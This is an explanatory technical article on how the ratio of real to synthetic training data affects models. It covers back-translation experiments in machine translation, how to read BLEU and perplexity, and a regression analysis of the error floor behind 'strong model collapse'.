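# Training on Mostly Synthetic Data: How the Ratio of Real to Generated Examples Biases a Model

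## What real and synthetic training data are, and how their ratio is measured

Synthetic training data is generated by a model, while real training data is produced by people, such as written sentences, translations or recordings of speech. For many tasks, developers have only a little real data but can generate almost any amount of synthetic data, so they train on a mixture that contains several times more synthetic data than real data. This often works better than training on the real data alone. But synthetic data contains the errors and typical patterns of the model that produced it (the generator), and the new model learns from more of them as the synthetic share grows.

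Machine translation researchers measured this trade-off first, between 2016 and 2018, and much of the vocabulary comes from them. They also call real sentence pairs "bitext", "parallel data" or "authentic data". *Investigating Backtranslation in Neural Machine Translation* (Poncelas, Shterionov and colleagues, 2018) uses the terms authentic, synthetic and hybrid data, where hybrid means a mixture of authentic and synthetic.

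### Why translation runs short of real data

A translation system learns from pairs of sentences with the same meaning, one in the source language it translates from and one in the target language it translates into. People have to produce these pairs, and few do, so text in a single language is far easier to find. In *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) had 4.2 million English–German pairs, compared with 160 million sentences in German alone and 118 million in English alone. In *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale*, Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2018) had 5.18 million pairs and 226 million German sentences.

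Web crawling has since enlarged the collections of both paired and single-language text, but the gap between them remains. Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues (2025), in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)*, extracted 380 million sentence pairs linking 50 languages to English. The English side of those pairs has 6.8 billion words, and the single-language text has about 7.6 trillion, more than a thousand times as many. The median language has 4 million pairs, and Sinhala has about 273,000. Bathla, Singla and Singla (2026) report in *Back-Translation Still Matters* that collections for poorly served languages are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than those for well-served ones.

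In *HPLT 3.0*, Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) machine-translated English web text into 36 languages and language variants, producing about 3.3 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of a word), or an average of about 90 billion per language. Their web collection holds 3.1 billion tokens of Galician, one of the 36. At that average, a Galician model trained on all of this text would have roughly thirty synthetic tokens for each real one.

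The label "real" is somewhat imprecise for web text. Oepen and colleagues had speakers of 23 languages check random documents for unnatural text, including word lists for search engines, boilerplate and obvious machine translation. The estimate for Czech was 24 to 30 percent of documents, though one annotator marked 34 percent and another 1 percent.

### Back-translation, step by step

Back-translation turns single-language text into training pairs. For an English-to-German translator, the starting data might be N real pairs and M German sentences with no English counterpart.

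1. Train a reverse model, German to English, on the N real pairs.
2. Run the reverse model on each of the M German sentences and keep its English output. One sentence that Edunov and colleagues print is "Diese gegensätzlichen Auffassungen von Fairness liegen nicht nur der politischen Debatte zugrunde." Their reverse model turned it into "These conflicting interpretations of fairness are not solely based on the political debate."
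3. Pair the two, with the machine's English as the input and the human's German as the answer.
4. Train the final English-to-German model on all N + M pairs.

Step 2 usually uses beam search, which keeps the most probable word sequences. The main alternative is sampling, which draws each word at random according to the model's probabilities. Sennrich and colleagues shuffled the synthetic pairs in with the real ones without marking which were synthetic. Translating 3.6 million sentences took them about a week on one graphics processor of the time.

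The reverse model made a serious mistake in this example. A human translation of the German reads "These competing principles of fairness underlie not only the political debate," but in the reverse model's English, the interpretations rest on the debate. The final model doesn't learn to write this faulty English, because only the source side is machine-made. It learns to produce the German sentence, which a person wrote, when given the faulty English.

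Bathla and colleagues tested how much it matters which side of a training pair is synthetic. They used LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small current language model with very little ability in Odia, a language of eastern India, and trained it on single-language text without human translations. When the model's own translations were the answers, 99 percent of its translations into Odia contained no Odia script after three rounds, and its ChrF++ score (a measure of the overlap in characters and words with a human translation) fell from 7.2 to 0.5. When the model's translations were the inputs and human sentences were the answers, a method called back-translation, the score rose to 19.4. Real pairs still helped a lot, since training on 1,000 of them alone gave a score of 25.1, and combining them with back-translation gave 41.3.

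Machine-made answers do less harm when there is more real data to start from. Fadaee and Monz (2018), in *Back-Translation Sampling by Targeting Difficult Words in Neural Machine Translation*, started with 4.5 million real English–German pairs and added as many synthetic ones. Pairs with machine-made German improved the translator, but on average by only about three fifths as much as pairs with machine-made English.

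Even a flawed English sentence, generated to match a German one, keeps the network using its input. Sennrich and colleagues tried pairing each German sentence with an empty placeholder instead. The gain was small, and they could not raise the proportion of such examples freely, because the network then stopped using the source sentence.

The technique is still in use. Bathla and colleagues found in 2026 that it beat continued pretraining, the usual way of training a language model on single-language text, for translation into Odia and Swahili. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) uses it to build data for a system covering 1,600 languages. Its protection does not extend to pretraining on synthetic documents, though. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict every token of a document, with no division into input and answer, so if a generator wrote the document, the model learns to predict the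 generator's choices.

### Loss, perplexity and BLEU

During training the model goes through each target sentence token by token and gives a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss for that token is the negative logarithm of the probability. Fadaee and Monz write the total over a training set as

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{(X,Y)} \sum_{i} -\log p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, X)$$

where X is the source sentence, $y_i$ is the i-th token of the target sentence Y, and $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model to make this sum smaller. Only target tokens appear in it as things to predict. In back-translation the machine's English therefore affects the loss only as the context from which the model predicts the German.

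Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short sentence the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. With natural logarithms, the losses are 0.69, 1.39, 1.39 and 2.08, the average is 1.39, and the exponential of that is 4. The model's average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means the text was easier for the model to predict. A single poorly predicted token can raise perplexity a lot. If the last probability had been 1/128, the perplexity would have been 8.

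Papers on synthetic data report perplexity for three different combinations of model and text, and a low number means something different in each.

A translator's perplexity on its own training data measures how easily it fits that data. Edunov and colleagues tracked it separately for real and synthetic pairs, and on pairs whose English came from beam search it fell below 2 after five passes through the data. Every synthetic set used the same German sentences, so the sets differed only in their English. Beam search produced data that was easier to fit than sampling did, but it led to worse translators, so low training perplexity is not a sign of a good translator.

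The translator's perplexity on held-out data, meaning human translations kept out of its training, comes much closer to measuring quality, and Fadaee and Monz plot it when they compare ratios. But it also depends on how closely the added text resembles the held-out data. The German sentences that Sennrich and colleagues added were newspaper text, and so was their held-out set. Part of any improvement may therefore come from the model having trained on more news, rather than from the quality of the synthetic English.

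Perplexity can also be measured on the synthetic text itself, using a language model that plays no part in the translation. Edunov and colleagues trained a simple model, which predicts each word from the four before it, on 4.1 million English sentences from the real pairs. It assigned a perplexity of 75 to human-written English, 72 to English generated by beam search, and 500 to English generated by sampling. These numbers measure how regular the synthetic text is, not how well a translator trained on it performs.

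BLEU scores a translator's output directly, by counting how many of its word sequences also occur in a human reference translation. For sequences of one, two, three and four words it takes the fraction that match, $q_1$ to $q_4$, and then

$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \cdot B \cdot (q_1 q_2 q_3 q_4)^{1/4}$$

Here B is a penalty for short output. It equals 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference, and otherwise $e^{1-r/c}$, where r is the reference length and c is the output length. A word counts as a match no more often than it occurs in the reference, so repeating "the" beyond that adds no matches.

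The two English versions of the fairness sentence show how this works. The human version contains 7 of the machine version's 13 words, 3 of its 12 two-word sequences, 1 of its 11 three-word sequences ("the political debate"), and none of its 10 four-word sequences. One zero makes the whole product zero, so researchers pool the counts over a test set of many sentences instead of scoring each sentence separately. BLEU also doesn't distinguish harmless mismatches from serious ones. In this example, writing "conflicting" for "competing" is harmless, but writing "based on" for "underlie" reverses the meaning.

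On this scale, back-translation raised Sennrich and colleagues' scores for English and German by 2.8 to 3.7 points, which they called a substantial improvement. Scores are safest to compare within one paper, because they depend on how the scorer splits text into words. For example, the best English–German system of Edunov and colleagues scored 35.0 under one convention and 33.8 under another.

### From a ratio to a share

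The real:synthetic ratio compares the number of real examples in the training set with the number of synthetic ones, so 1:4 means four synthetic examples for every real one. The synthetic share, p, is the fraction of the examples the model sees in training that are synthetic.

Jiao, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Alternated Training with Synthetic and Authentic Data for Neural Machine Translation*, write out the objective that connects the two. The final model should maximise

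$$\frac{1}{N+M}\left(\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log P(y_n \mid x_n) + \sum_{m=1}^{M}\log P(y_m \mid \hat{x}_m)\right)$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the machine-made source sentence for the human target sentence $y_m$. Every pair has the same weight, so synthetic pairs make up M/(N+M) of the terms, and with plain shuffling that fraction is p. The three mixtures that Fadaee and Monz compared, with 4.5 million real pairs in each, convert as follows.

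| Real:synthetic ratio | All pairs | Synthetic share (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 9 million | 0.50 |
| 1:4 | 23 million | 0.80 |
| 1:10 | 50 million | 0.91 |

The last step raises the synthetic share only from 0.80 to 0.91, but it cuts the real share by more than half, from one pair in five to one in eleven.

The ratio in the dataset determines p only if the model trains on every pair equally often. The model trains on small groups of examples called batches and updates its parameters after each one, and whoever builds the batches can draw some examples more often than others. Edunov and colleagues give the example of 5 million real and 10 million synthetic pairs. A plain shuffle makes the batches two thirds synthetic, while drawing each real pair twice as often (an upsampling rate of 2) makes them half synthetic. Their largest run had about 44 synthetic pairs for each real one, a synthetic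 share of 0.98 in the dataset. They drew the real pairs 16 times as often, which works out to a synthetic share of about 0.73 in the batches.

Translation papers usually count sentences in these ratios, but the loss is summed over tokens, so p measured in tokens will differ somewhat if the synthetic sentences are longer or shorter than the real ones. The notation also varies. In *Exploring Benefits of Transfer Learning in Neural Machine Translation* (2020), a thesis with experiments on Gujarati and English, "authentic:synthetic 10:1" means that the mixture contained ten copies of each real pair and a synthetic set twenty times the size of the original real set. The synthetic share was therefore about 0.67, whereas an ordinary 10:1 ratio would make it 0.09.

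## Translation quality and perplexity at different ratios

In 2018, two groups of researchers each trained German-to-English translation models on a fixed set of real sentence pairs plus growing amounts of back-translated pairs. Both groups used recurrent networks, which the Transformer has since largely replaced. In both experiments, translation quality rose, levelled off and then fell, but one fall was more than twenty times as large as the other. Quality did not fall at all in several other experiments that used far more synthetic than real data.

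### From 1:1 to 1:10

Fadaee and Monz used 4.5 million real German–English pairs from WMT, an annual translation competition. They back-translated randomly chosen English sentences into German and trained a two-layer recurrent network at three ratios of real to synthetic pairs. The last column below shows each system's average BLEU score on the competition's news test sets from four years.

| Real:synthetic ratio | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | Average |
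|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:0 | 26.7 | 27.6 | 32.5 | 28.1 | 28.7 |
| 1:1 | 28.7 | 29.7 | 36.3 | 30.8 | 31.4 |
| 1:4 | 29.1 | 30.0 | 36.9 | 31.1 | 31.8 |
| 1:10 | 22.8 | 23.6 | 29.2 | 23.9 | 24.9 |

The first 4.5 million synthetic pairs raised the translator's score by about 2.7 points, and the next 13.5 million raised it by only 0.4. Adding another 27 million, which brought the ratio of real to synthetic pairs to 1:10, lowered the score by 6.9 points, to nearly 4 points below that of the translator trained on real data alone. The 1:10 system scored below this baseline on every test set, by between 3.3 and 4.2 points.

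In the same paper, Fadaee and Monz also trained a translator on half of their real pairs (2.25 million) with no synthetic data, and it averaged 26.1. The system trained on all 4.5 million real pairs and 45 million synthetic ones did worse.

To test the quality of the synthetic data, Fadaee and Monz trained a reverse model on the first half of the real pairs and used it to back-translate the English side of the second half. Adding these synthetic pairs raised the average from 26.1 to 28.2, while adding the human versions of the same pairs raised it to 28.7. At 1:1, synthetic pairs therefore gave about four fifths of the benefit of real ones. This makes the collapse at 1:10 harder to explain. If each synthetic pair is almost as useful as a real one, adding ten for every real pair should not be worse than adding none. Fadaee and Monz concluded that the ratio matters more than the quality of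 the synthetic data.

They also tracked perplexity on their held-out development set. The curves for the three mixtures start close together. The 1:4 curve then runs below the 1:1 curve, while the 1:10 curve turns upward after what they describe as 1 million training instances. The three mixtures therefore rank in the same order by perplexity as by BLEU. Their explanation is that at a high ratio the model becomes biased towards noise in the synthetic data and "unlearns the parameters completely".

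A rising development curve usually means overfitting, in which a model memorises examples it has seen many times and gets worse on others. Sennrich and colleagues recorded a clear case in their Turkish–English experiments, but the model that overfitted there was trained without synthetic data, on only 320,000 real pairs. Adding synthetic pairs delayed the overfitting.

Overfitting is an unlikely cause of the rise at 1:10, because the model had repeated little of the data by then. The curve turned upward after 2 percent of one pass through the 50 million pairs if an "instance" is a sentence pair, or after about 1.3 passes if it is a batch of 64 pairs. The remaining explanations are the bias that Fadaee and Monz proposed and a training run that became unstable for some other reason, and the curve alone can't distinguish them.

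If the 1:10 model had been saved before its development perplexity began to rise, its BLEU score would probably have been much closer to that of the 1:4 system. A score so far below the baseline suggests that the model was saved after the rise, so the result may partly reflect when training stopped.

Changing how sentences were chosen helped more than changing the ratio. At a 1:1 ratio, Fadaee and Monz raised the average by 1.3 points, from 31.4 to 32.7, by picking sentences with words that were hard for the model to predict instead of picking at random. Quadrupling the amount of randomly chosen synthetic data had raised it by 0.4.

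### A much smaller fall with one million real pairs

*Investigating Backtranslation in Neural Machine Translation*, the other 2018 study, used a cleaner design. Poncelas and colleagues trained a reverse model on 1 million pairs from a German–English corpus. They used it to back-translate the English side of further pairs from the same corpus, and added the results to the million real pairs in steps of 500,000. For comparison, they trained systems on the same English sentences with their original German. At each size, the two training sets differ only in whether the added German came from the corpus or the reverse model, so neither has the advantage of a closer match to the test topics.

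| Pairs in total | Ratio in the mixed set | BLEU, mixed | BLEU, all real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1:0 | 22.78 | 22.78 |
| 1.5 million | 1:0.5 | 23.78 | 23.47 |
| 2 million | 1:1 | 24.21 | 23.82 |
| 2.5 million | 1:1.5 | 24.20 | 24.19 |
| 3 million | 1:2 | 24.42 | 24.46 |
| 3.5 million | 1:2.5 | 24.13 | 24.35 |

The mixed systems score highest at 1:2 and then lose 0.29 points, or 1.2 percent. Poncelas and colleagues suggested that beyond this ratio the synthetic data starts to overpower the real data. Scores on three other automatic metrics, TER, METEOR and chrF, are also best at 1:2.

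But the all-real systems also peak at 3 million pairs and get worse at 3.5 million, again on all four metrics. Their BLEU score drops less, by 0.11 points, but synthetic data can't have caused the drop. Something else in the set-up, or chance, can evidently lower the score at that size.

The paper contains enough data to estimate how much of this is chance. Poncelas and colleagues trained another all-real series on a different stretch of the same corpus, and it kept improving up to 3.5 million pairs. At equal sizes, the two all-real series differ by 0.06 to 0.21 points. The fall of 0.29 points is only a little larger, and it comes from one run on one test set of 2,169 sentences, so it is weak evidence for a tipping point. Poncelas and colleagues left open whether a true one exists.

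Their choice of vocabulary may also have contributed. The networks' vocabulary was limited to about 50,000 whole words in each language, and as the synthetic part grew, the reverse model's narrower range of German words filled more of it. The vocabulary covered 66.1 percent of the test set's words at 1:0.5 and 63.8 percent at 1:2.5, while coverage stayed near 67 percent for the all-real sets. Systems that split rare words into smaller pieces largely avoid this problem. Fadaee and Monz did split words, so vocabulary coverage can't explain the much larger fall they found.

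The Poncelas result agrees only loosely with Fadaee and Monz's, though they cite it as consistent with their own. Quality was already falling at 1:2.5 in one study and still rising at 1:4 in the other. The losses from the peak were 1.2 percent and about 22 percent, respectively.

### The origin of the claim

Fadaee and Monz present their experiment as a follow-up to work by Sennrich and colleagues, whom they credit with showing that higher ratios of synthetic data lower translation quality. Fadaee's 2020 doctoral thesis, *Understanding and Enhancing the Use of Context for Machine Translation*, reprints the experiment and repeats the attribution. However, Sennrich and colleagues' paper doesn't contain that result for back-translated data.

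The finding from Sennrich and colleagues concerns their other method, in which each single-language sentence has an empty placeholder as its source. Mixing these examples with real pairs at 1:1 raised BLEU by 0.4 to 0.5 for English to German and by 0.6 for Turkish to English. In a footnote to the Turkish result, they report that BLEU fell when they tried higher ratios, but they give no figures.

They attribute the fall to the output layer, which turns the network's internal state into a probability for each possible next word. The network has to translate when it is given a real source sentence, but when it is given a placeholder, it can only predict the next word from the words before it, as an ordinary language model does. The best output-layer parameters differ between these two tasks. If most examples have a placeholder, the layer's parameters end up suited to language modelling, and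 the network "unlearns" its dependence on the source.

Sennrich and colleagues proposed back-translation to fix this problem, since even a flawed source sentence keeps the network using its input. The mechanism behind the footnote therefore applies to back-translated data only to the extent that the machine's translations are so bad that the network learns to ignore them.

"Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data" reports back-translating only about 2 percent of its German sentences and suggests that larger synthetic sets might bring bigger gains. Later papers cite it for the opposite view. It left the effect of the amount of synthetic data to future research.

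Later authors also treated the proportions in that paper as a recommendation. *Exploring Benefits of Transfer Learning in Neural Machine Translation*, Kocmi's 2020 thesis, calls 1:1 the ratio that Sennrich and colleagues proposed. Sennrich and colleagues used close to equal amounts of the two kinds of data, but they did not test other amounts of back-translated data, so they had no evidence that 1:1 was best.

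### What else changes along with the ratio

Adding synthetic data changes several things at once, and neither 2018 study could fully separate them. Training length is the most important. If every system trains on the same number of examples, the 1:10 system trains on each real pair about 5.5 times less often than the 1:1 system. If every system instead makes the same number of passes through its own training set, each real pair appears equally often, but the 1:10 system trains for about 5.5 times as long.

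The same choice affects the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model's parameters. Training usually starts with a high rate and lowers it later. If the schedule counts passes through the data, a much larger training set leads to many more updates at the high rate, which can make a recurrent network unstable whether or not the data is synthetic.

Poncelas and colleagues trained every system for 13 passes with the same settings, so the largest mixed system processed 45.5 million examples and the smallest 19.5 million. Their all-real systems control for this difference because their training sets grew by the same amounts. Fadaee and Monz had no such control at 1:10. It would have required about 50 million real pairs, and they had 4.5 million.

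The number of runs is another weakness. Fadaee and Monz mark only the real-only and 1:1 systems as averages of three training runs. The 1:10 system does badly on all four test sets, but all four scores come from the same training run, so one failed run could explain them. The loss of 4 points against the baseline is too large to be ordinary variation between runs.

Neither group varied how the reverse model generated its sentences, and both used small recurrent networks. Edunov and colleagues, also in 2018, trained Transformers with up to 226 million synthetic sentences, and translation quality kept improving, but they drew the real pairs more often than the synthetic ones. Their experiments therefore differ from those of the other two groups in the network, the batching and the amount of data. In her 2020 thesis, Fadaee takes this result into account and calls it crucial to show the model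 real data more often when the ratio is this high. She also writes that the model becomes too biased towards the synthetic data, whereas in 2018 she wrote that it unlearned its parameters completely.

### Higher ratios without a collapse

Before 2018, Sennrich and colleagues trained a Turkish-to-English system on 320,000 real pairs and 3.2 million back-translated ones. The German–English system later collapsed at this same 1:10 dataset ratio, but here BLEU rose by an average of 2.7 points over four test sets. The difference is in the training mix. The Turkish-to-English network was trained on 8.4 million examples of each kind, so the synthetic share was 0.5, with each real pair repeated about 26 times and each synthetic pair fewer than 3 times. This result shows that a 1:10 ratio in the dataset is not harmful in itself, but it doesn't prove that the synthetic share caused the later collapse,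 since the languages, networks and amounts of data also differ.

As a control, they also back-translated the English side of the real Turkish–English pairs and mixed the result with the originals, which added no new English sentences. BLEU still rose by 1.7 points. More than half of the benefit in that experiment therefore came from giving a small dataset more varied inputs, which makes it harder to memorise. A translation model that starts with millions of real pairs has less to gain from this.

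Kocmi tested a language with even less data. *Exploring Benefits of Transfer Learning in Neural Machine Translation* also states that a higher synthetic ratio doesn't help but doesn't significantly lower performance either. That statement summarizes the Poncelas experiment, which stopped at 1:2.5, and is not a separate result.

Kocmi's own test used 172,000 real Gujarati–English pairs and 3.6 million back-translated ones, a ratio of about 1:20. The network had first learned to translate Czech, then trained on the real Gujarati pairs, and then gone through a round of back-translation. Over the two rounds of back-translation, its Gujarati-to-English score rose from 9.2 to 14.2 and then to 16.2 BLEU. In the second round, Kocmi varied the mixture by repeating the real pairs. More copies made the translations worse, so the mixtures dominated by synthetic data did best.

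This translator was very weak and had few real pairs, so it could learn something from almost any additional English text. Fadaee and Monz's German–English network was much stronger to begin with and had more quality to lose. Kocmi also did not look for an upper limit, leaving open whether still more synthetic data would help and where it might start to hurt.

*Tag-less Back-Translation* (2019) compares real-to-synthetic ratios of 1:1, 1:3 and 1:5 for translation between Vietnamese and English. Its hypothesis is that quality starts to fall only when the model can't tell real from synthetic data. When each synthetic sentence was labeled, the best scores rose from 1:1 to 1:3. With the paper's own method, which keeps the two kinds of data apart during training, they rose steadily as the share of synthetic data grew. The experiment stops at 1:5, half the ratio at which the German–English system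 collapsed, so quality could still fall at higher ratios.

### Recent systems and newer metrics

Studies from 2025 and 2026 start from large pretrained models and often use metrics other than BLEU. Ravikumar, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) found a rise followed by a fall in translation quality in *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation*. They studied three languages with almost no digital text: Kalamang, from Indonesia; Tuatschin, a Romansh dialect from Switzerland; and Mandan, from North Dakota. For each language, they took 400 example sentences per configuration from a grammar book. Gemini 2.5 Flash then produced variants of each sentence by replacing one word and applying the book's grammatical rules. They fine-tuned the same model to translate into English on 5, 10, 15 or 20 variants per sentence, and compared it with a version fine-tuned on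 the 750 to 900 real pairs from the book.

The figures below are average differences from that real-only version in ChrF++, the character and word overlap score.

| Language | Fewest variants (5 per sentence) | 15 per sentence | 20 per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuatschin | −7.1 | +2.2 | — |
| Mandan | — | −0.8 | −3.7 |

Kalamang was the only one of the three languages to gain from synthetic data at every amount, by 3.6 points with 10 variants and 3.5 with 20. Another needed a minimum amount to gain, and the third never gained on average and did much worse at the largest amount.

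Ravikumar and colleagues looked at the Mandan translations to find out why. With 20 variants per sentence, the model had begun to write grammatical annotations, of the kind that linguists print under example sentences, instead of English translations. The model copied this defect from the generated examples once it had seen enough of them. This explanation is more concrete than a general bias towards noise, and they could not have found it from the score alone.

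However, the experiment doesn't test a ratio of real to synthetic data as the 2018 studies did. The largest training set had about 7,660 examples, the number left from 400 times 20 variants after the researchers removed the 4.2 percent that were malformed. Since the variants account for the whole set, the fine-tuning data was apparently all synthetic at every amount, and only its volume changed.

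de Gibert, Attieh and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Low-Resource MT via Synthetic Data Generation with LLMs*, compared mixing with purely synthetic training at a larger scale. They had GPT-4o translate English records of the European Parliament into seven languages, which gave them more than 2 million pairs per language. The machine wrote the target side this time, so the protection that back-translation offers is missing. They measured quality with chrF, which counts overlapping character sequences.

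For three of the languages, they trained small translation models from scratch on the synthetic pairs, real pairs from the web, or both.

| Training data | Basque | Icelandic | Macedonian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only | 53.0 | 49.9 | 57.7 |
| Real only | 54.6 | 50.6 | 62.1 |
| Both | 56.2 | 53.4 | 62.9 |

The mixture scored best in all three languages, even Macedonian, where the synthetic data alone scored more than 4 points below the real data.

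The result was different when de Gibert and colleagues fine-tuned OPUS-MT translation models on the synthetic pairs alone. These models had already been trained on large collections of real pairs. Five of the seven languages improved, with Scottish Gaelic gaining 10.5 points, but Macedonian lost 2.5 points and Ukrainian lost 3.2. These two languages had the most real data, and native speakers had rated GPT-4o's translations highest for them, so poor synthetic data is unlikely to explain the losses.

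They suggest that a model with enough real training ends up fitting the synthetic examples too closely. Their table supports a more specific reading, that training on synthetic data alone seems to pull different models towards about the same level, improving those that start below it and worsening those that start above it. They also fine-tuned NLLB, a multilingual translator, on the same synthetic pairs. Before fine-tuning, NLLB was 5.7 points behind OPUS-MT on Ukrainian and 4.3 behind on Macedonian. Afterwards, NLLB had risen and OPUS-MT had fallen, leaving them within 0.4 points of each other in both languages. The two ended less than 1 point apart in six of the seven languages.

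The subject matter of the data may partly explain that level, since parliamentary debates differ from the general text in the test set. Either way, the same synthetic corpus improved Macedonian translation when real pairs stayed in the mixture and worsened it when they didn't. De Gibert and colleagues did not test intermediate proportions, and they leave the best way to combine the two kinds of data to future work.

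## How the synthetic share shifts what a model learns

Most of the researchers above shuffled real and synthetic examples together and trained their models to minimise the average loss over all of them. If a fraction p of the examples is synthetic, that average has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_p(w) = (1-p)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{real}}(w) + p\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{syn}}(w)$$

Here w stands for the model's parameters. Users will give the model real text, so only the real loss matters to them. But training lowers the weighted sum, and the parameters that minimise that sum usually don't minimise the real loss. The gap between the two sets of parameters grows with p and with the disagreement between the two kinds of data.

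### The bias in linear regression

Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a translation network, but for linear regression the solution takes a few lines. Linear regression predicts a number y from a list of input numbers x by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the products. Suppose that real examples follow the weights $w_1$ and synthetic examples follow $w_2 = w_1 + \delta$, each with some random noise, and that the inputs come from the same distribution in both cases. This happens, for instance, when a generator labels real inputs and makes systematic mistakes. The mismatch δ is the difference between the generator's rule and the true one. Averaged over many examples, each loss is a squared distance plus a constant for the noise:

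$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{real}}(w) = \tfrac12\|w-w_1\|_H^2 + \text{const}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{syn}}(w) = \tfrac12\|w-w_1-\delta\|_H^2 + \text{const}$$

The notation $\|v\|_H^2$ means the average of $(x \cdot v)^2$ over the inputs, so it measures how far apart two sets of weights are in their predictions. The mixed loss is smallest where its gradient is zero:

$$(1-p)(w-w_1) + p\,(w-w_1-\delta) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad w = w_1 + p\,\delta$$

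The fitted weights lie on the straight line from the true weights to the generator's, a fraction $p$ of the way along. Their squared error on real data, excluding the noise that no model can predict, is $p^2\|\delta\|_H^2$. More data in the same proportions doesn't reduce this error, so researchers call it a floor.

If the true rule is y = 2x and the generator's rule is y = 3x, a model trained on a 1:4 mixture of real and synthetic examples learns y = 2.8x. Its weight is off by 0.8, while a model trained only on synthetic data would be off by 1, so the mixture leaves 0.64 of the synthetic-only squared error. That fraction is 0.25 at 1:1 and 0.83 at 1:10. The real examples don't fully correct the model because they are outnumbered. At 1:10 the learned weight is about 2.91. Each real example pulls it down ten times as strongly as each synthetic example pulls it up, but there are ten times as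 many synthetic examples, so the two effects cancel.

### Why some synthetic data still helps

The floor is the error that remains with unlimited data. A model trained on limited data also has estimation error, because it fits some of the noise in its examples, and extra examples reduce that error even if they are synthetic. Suppose N real examples alone leave an estimation error of V. This error shrinks in proportion to the number of examples. With the real data fixed, a mixture with synthetic share p has N/(1−p) examples in total, so its estimation error is V(1−p). Writing Δ for the squared mismatch $\|\delta\|_H^2$, the total is

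$$\text{error} = V(1-p) + \Delta p^2$$

The following numbers are an illustration with V = 0.10 and Δ = 0.12, and don't come from an experiment.

| Real:synthetic ratio | Synthetic share (p) | Estimation error | Bias | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:0 | 0 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 1:1 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.030 | 0.080 |
| 1:4 | 0.80 | 0.020 | 0.077 | 0.097 |
| 1:10 | 0.91 | 0.009 | 0.099 | 0.108 |

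The error is lowest at p = V/(2Δ), which is about 0.42 here, or 0.7 synthetic examples for each real one. At p = V/Δ, or about five synthetic examples for each real one, the error is the same as with real data alone, and above that it is higher.

Both thresholds depend on how V compares with Δ. If V is at least twice Δ, the error keeps falling however much synthetic data is added. This fits Kocmi's Gujarati translator, which had only 172,000 real pairs, and so a large V, and did best when trained on mixtures that were almost entirely synthetic. The formula also fits the fine-tuning results of de Gibert and colleagues, because it gives an error of Δ at p = 1 regardless of V, and their different translators ended up at about the same level after training on synthetic pairs alone.

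The formula doesn't explain the collapse of the German–English translator at 1:10. As a rough check, if lost BLEU points are counted as the error, the gains Fadaee and Monz measured (2.7 points at 1:1 and 3.1 at 1:4) give a V of about 7.9 and a Δ of about 5.1. The formula then predicts a gain of 3.0 points at 1:10, for a score near 31.7, but they measured 24.9. BLEU is not a squared error, so the exact prediction is unreliable. But p rises only from 0.80 to 0.91 between 1:4 and 1:10, and the bias changes too little over that step to lower the score by seven points. This adds to the suspicion that something else went wrong in that training run.

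*Beyond Real Data* (Shidani and Farghly, 2025) derives a similar U-shaped curve from a more general argument. It uses algorithmic stability, which measures how much a trained model changes when one of its training examples changes, to derive an upper bound on the test error. The ratio that minimises this bound depends on the Wasserstein distance between the real and synthetic data, which is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. Because this ratio minimises a bound rather than the test error itself, the best ratio for a given model may be different.

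These calculations all weight each example equally, but developers can weight real and synthetic examples differently. *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data* (Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu, 2024) found that choosing the weights well is crucial for benefiting from the extra data.

### Strong model collapse

The two terms of the formula are the leading terms of a theorem in *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2025). "Model collapse" usually means the loss of quality in models that train on the output of other models. Dohmatob and colleagues call their version strong because it occurs at any fixed synthetic share, however small.

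They prove it for ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Their main results assume that real and synthetic inputs follow the same normal distribution, and that the generator's mismatch is random and unrelated to the true weights. The number of input features, d, and the number of examples, n, go to infinity while their ratio and p stay fixed. Under these assumptions, the test error on real data is the usual sum of bias and variance plus a third term that comes only from the mismatch.

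The result is simplest without the penalty, with more examples than features and with features that are independent and equally variable. Writing φ for d/n, σ² for the variance of the noise and c² for the average squared difference between the generator's labels and the true ones, the error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2\varphi}{1-\varphi} + \left(p^2 + p(1-p)\frac{\varphi}{1-\varphi}\right)c^2$$

As the training set grows relative to the number of features, φ goes to zero and only the p²c² term remains. In this setting, removing that floor requires the synthetic share to go to zero.

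The abstract of the first version of *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) gave 1 percent as an example of a harmful fraction of synthetic data, and the published version gives 1 in 1,000. The claim is correct but easy to misread. When 1 percent of the data is synthetic (p = 0.01), the error floor is one ten-thousandth of the error from training only on synthetic data. If the noise and the mismatch are equally large, the estimation error falls to that floor only with 10,000 examples per feature. The theorem shows that additional data eventually stops helping at any fixed synthetic share, but it doesn't show that 1 percent causes noticeable damage in a model of ordinary size.

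Dohmatob and colleagues also trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on BabiStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had it write new stories from the same prompts. They then trained models on mixtures with synthetic shares from 0.001 to 1. Moderate amounts of synthetic text delayed the improvement that comes with more training data. The loss had not levelled off, though they expect it eventually would. The "real" data was also synthetic, because another language model, Mixtral-8x7B, wrote BabiStories. The experiment still measures the effect of a mismatch, since the test stories came from a different source than the GPT-2 stories, but it shows little about the gap between human and machine text.

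All of this describes a single round, in which one generator produces the synthetic data once. Over repeated generations, each model trains on the output of earlier ones, and the mismatch can build up. In *Collapse or Thrive*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) studied this process under three ways of reusing the data.

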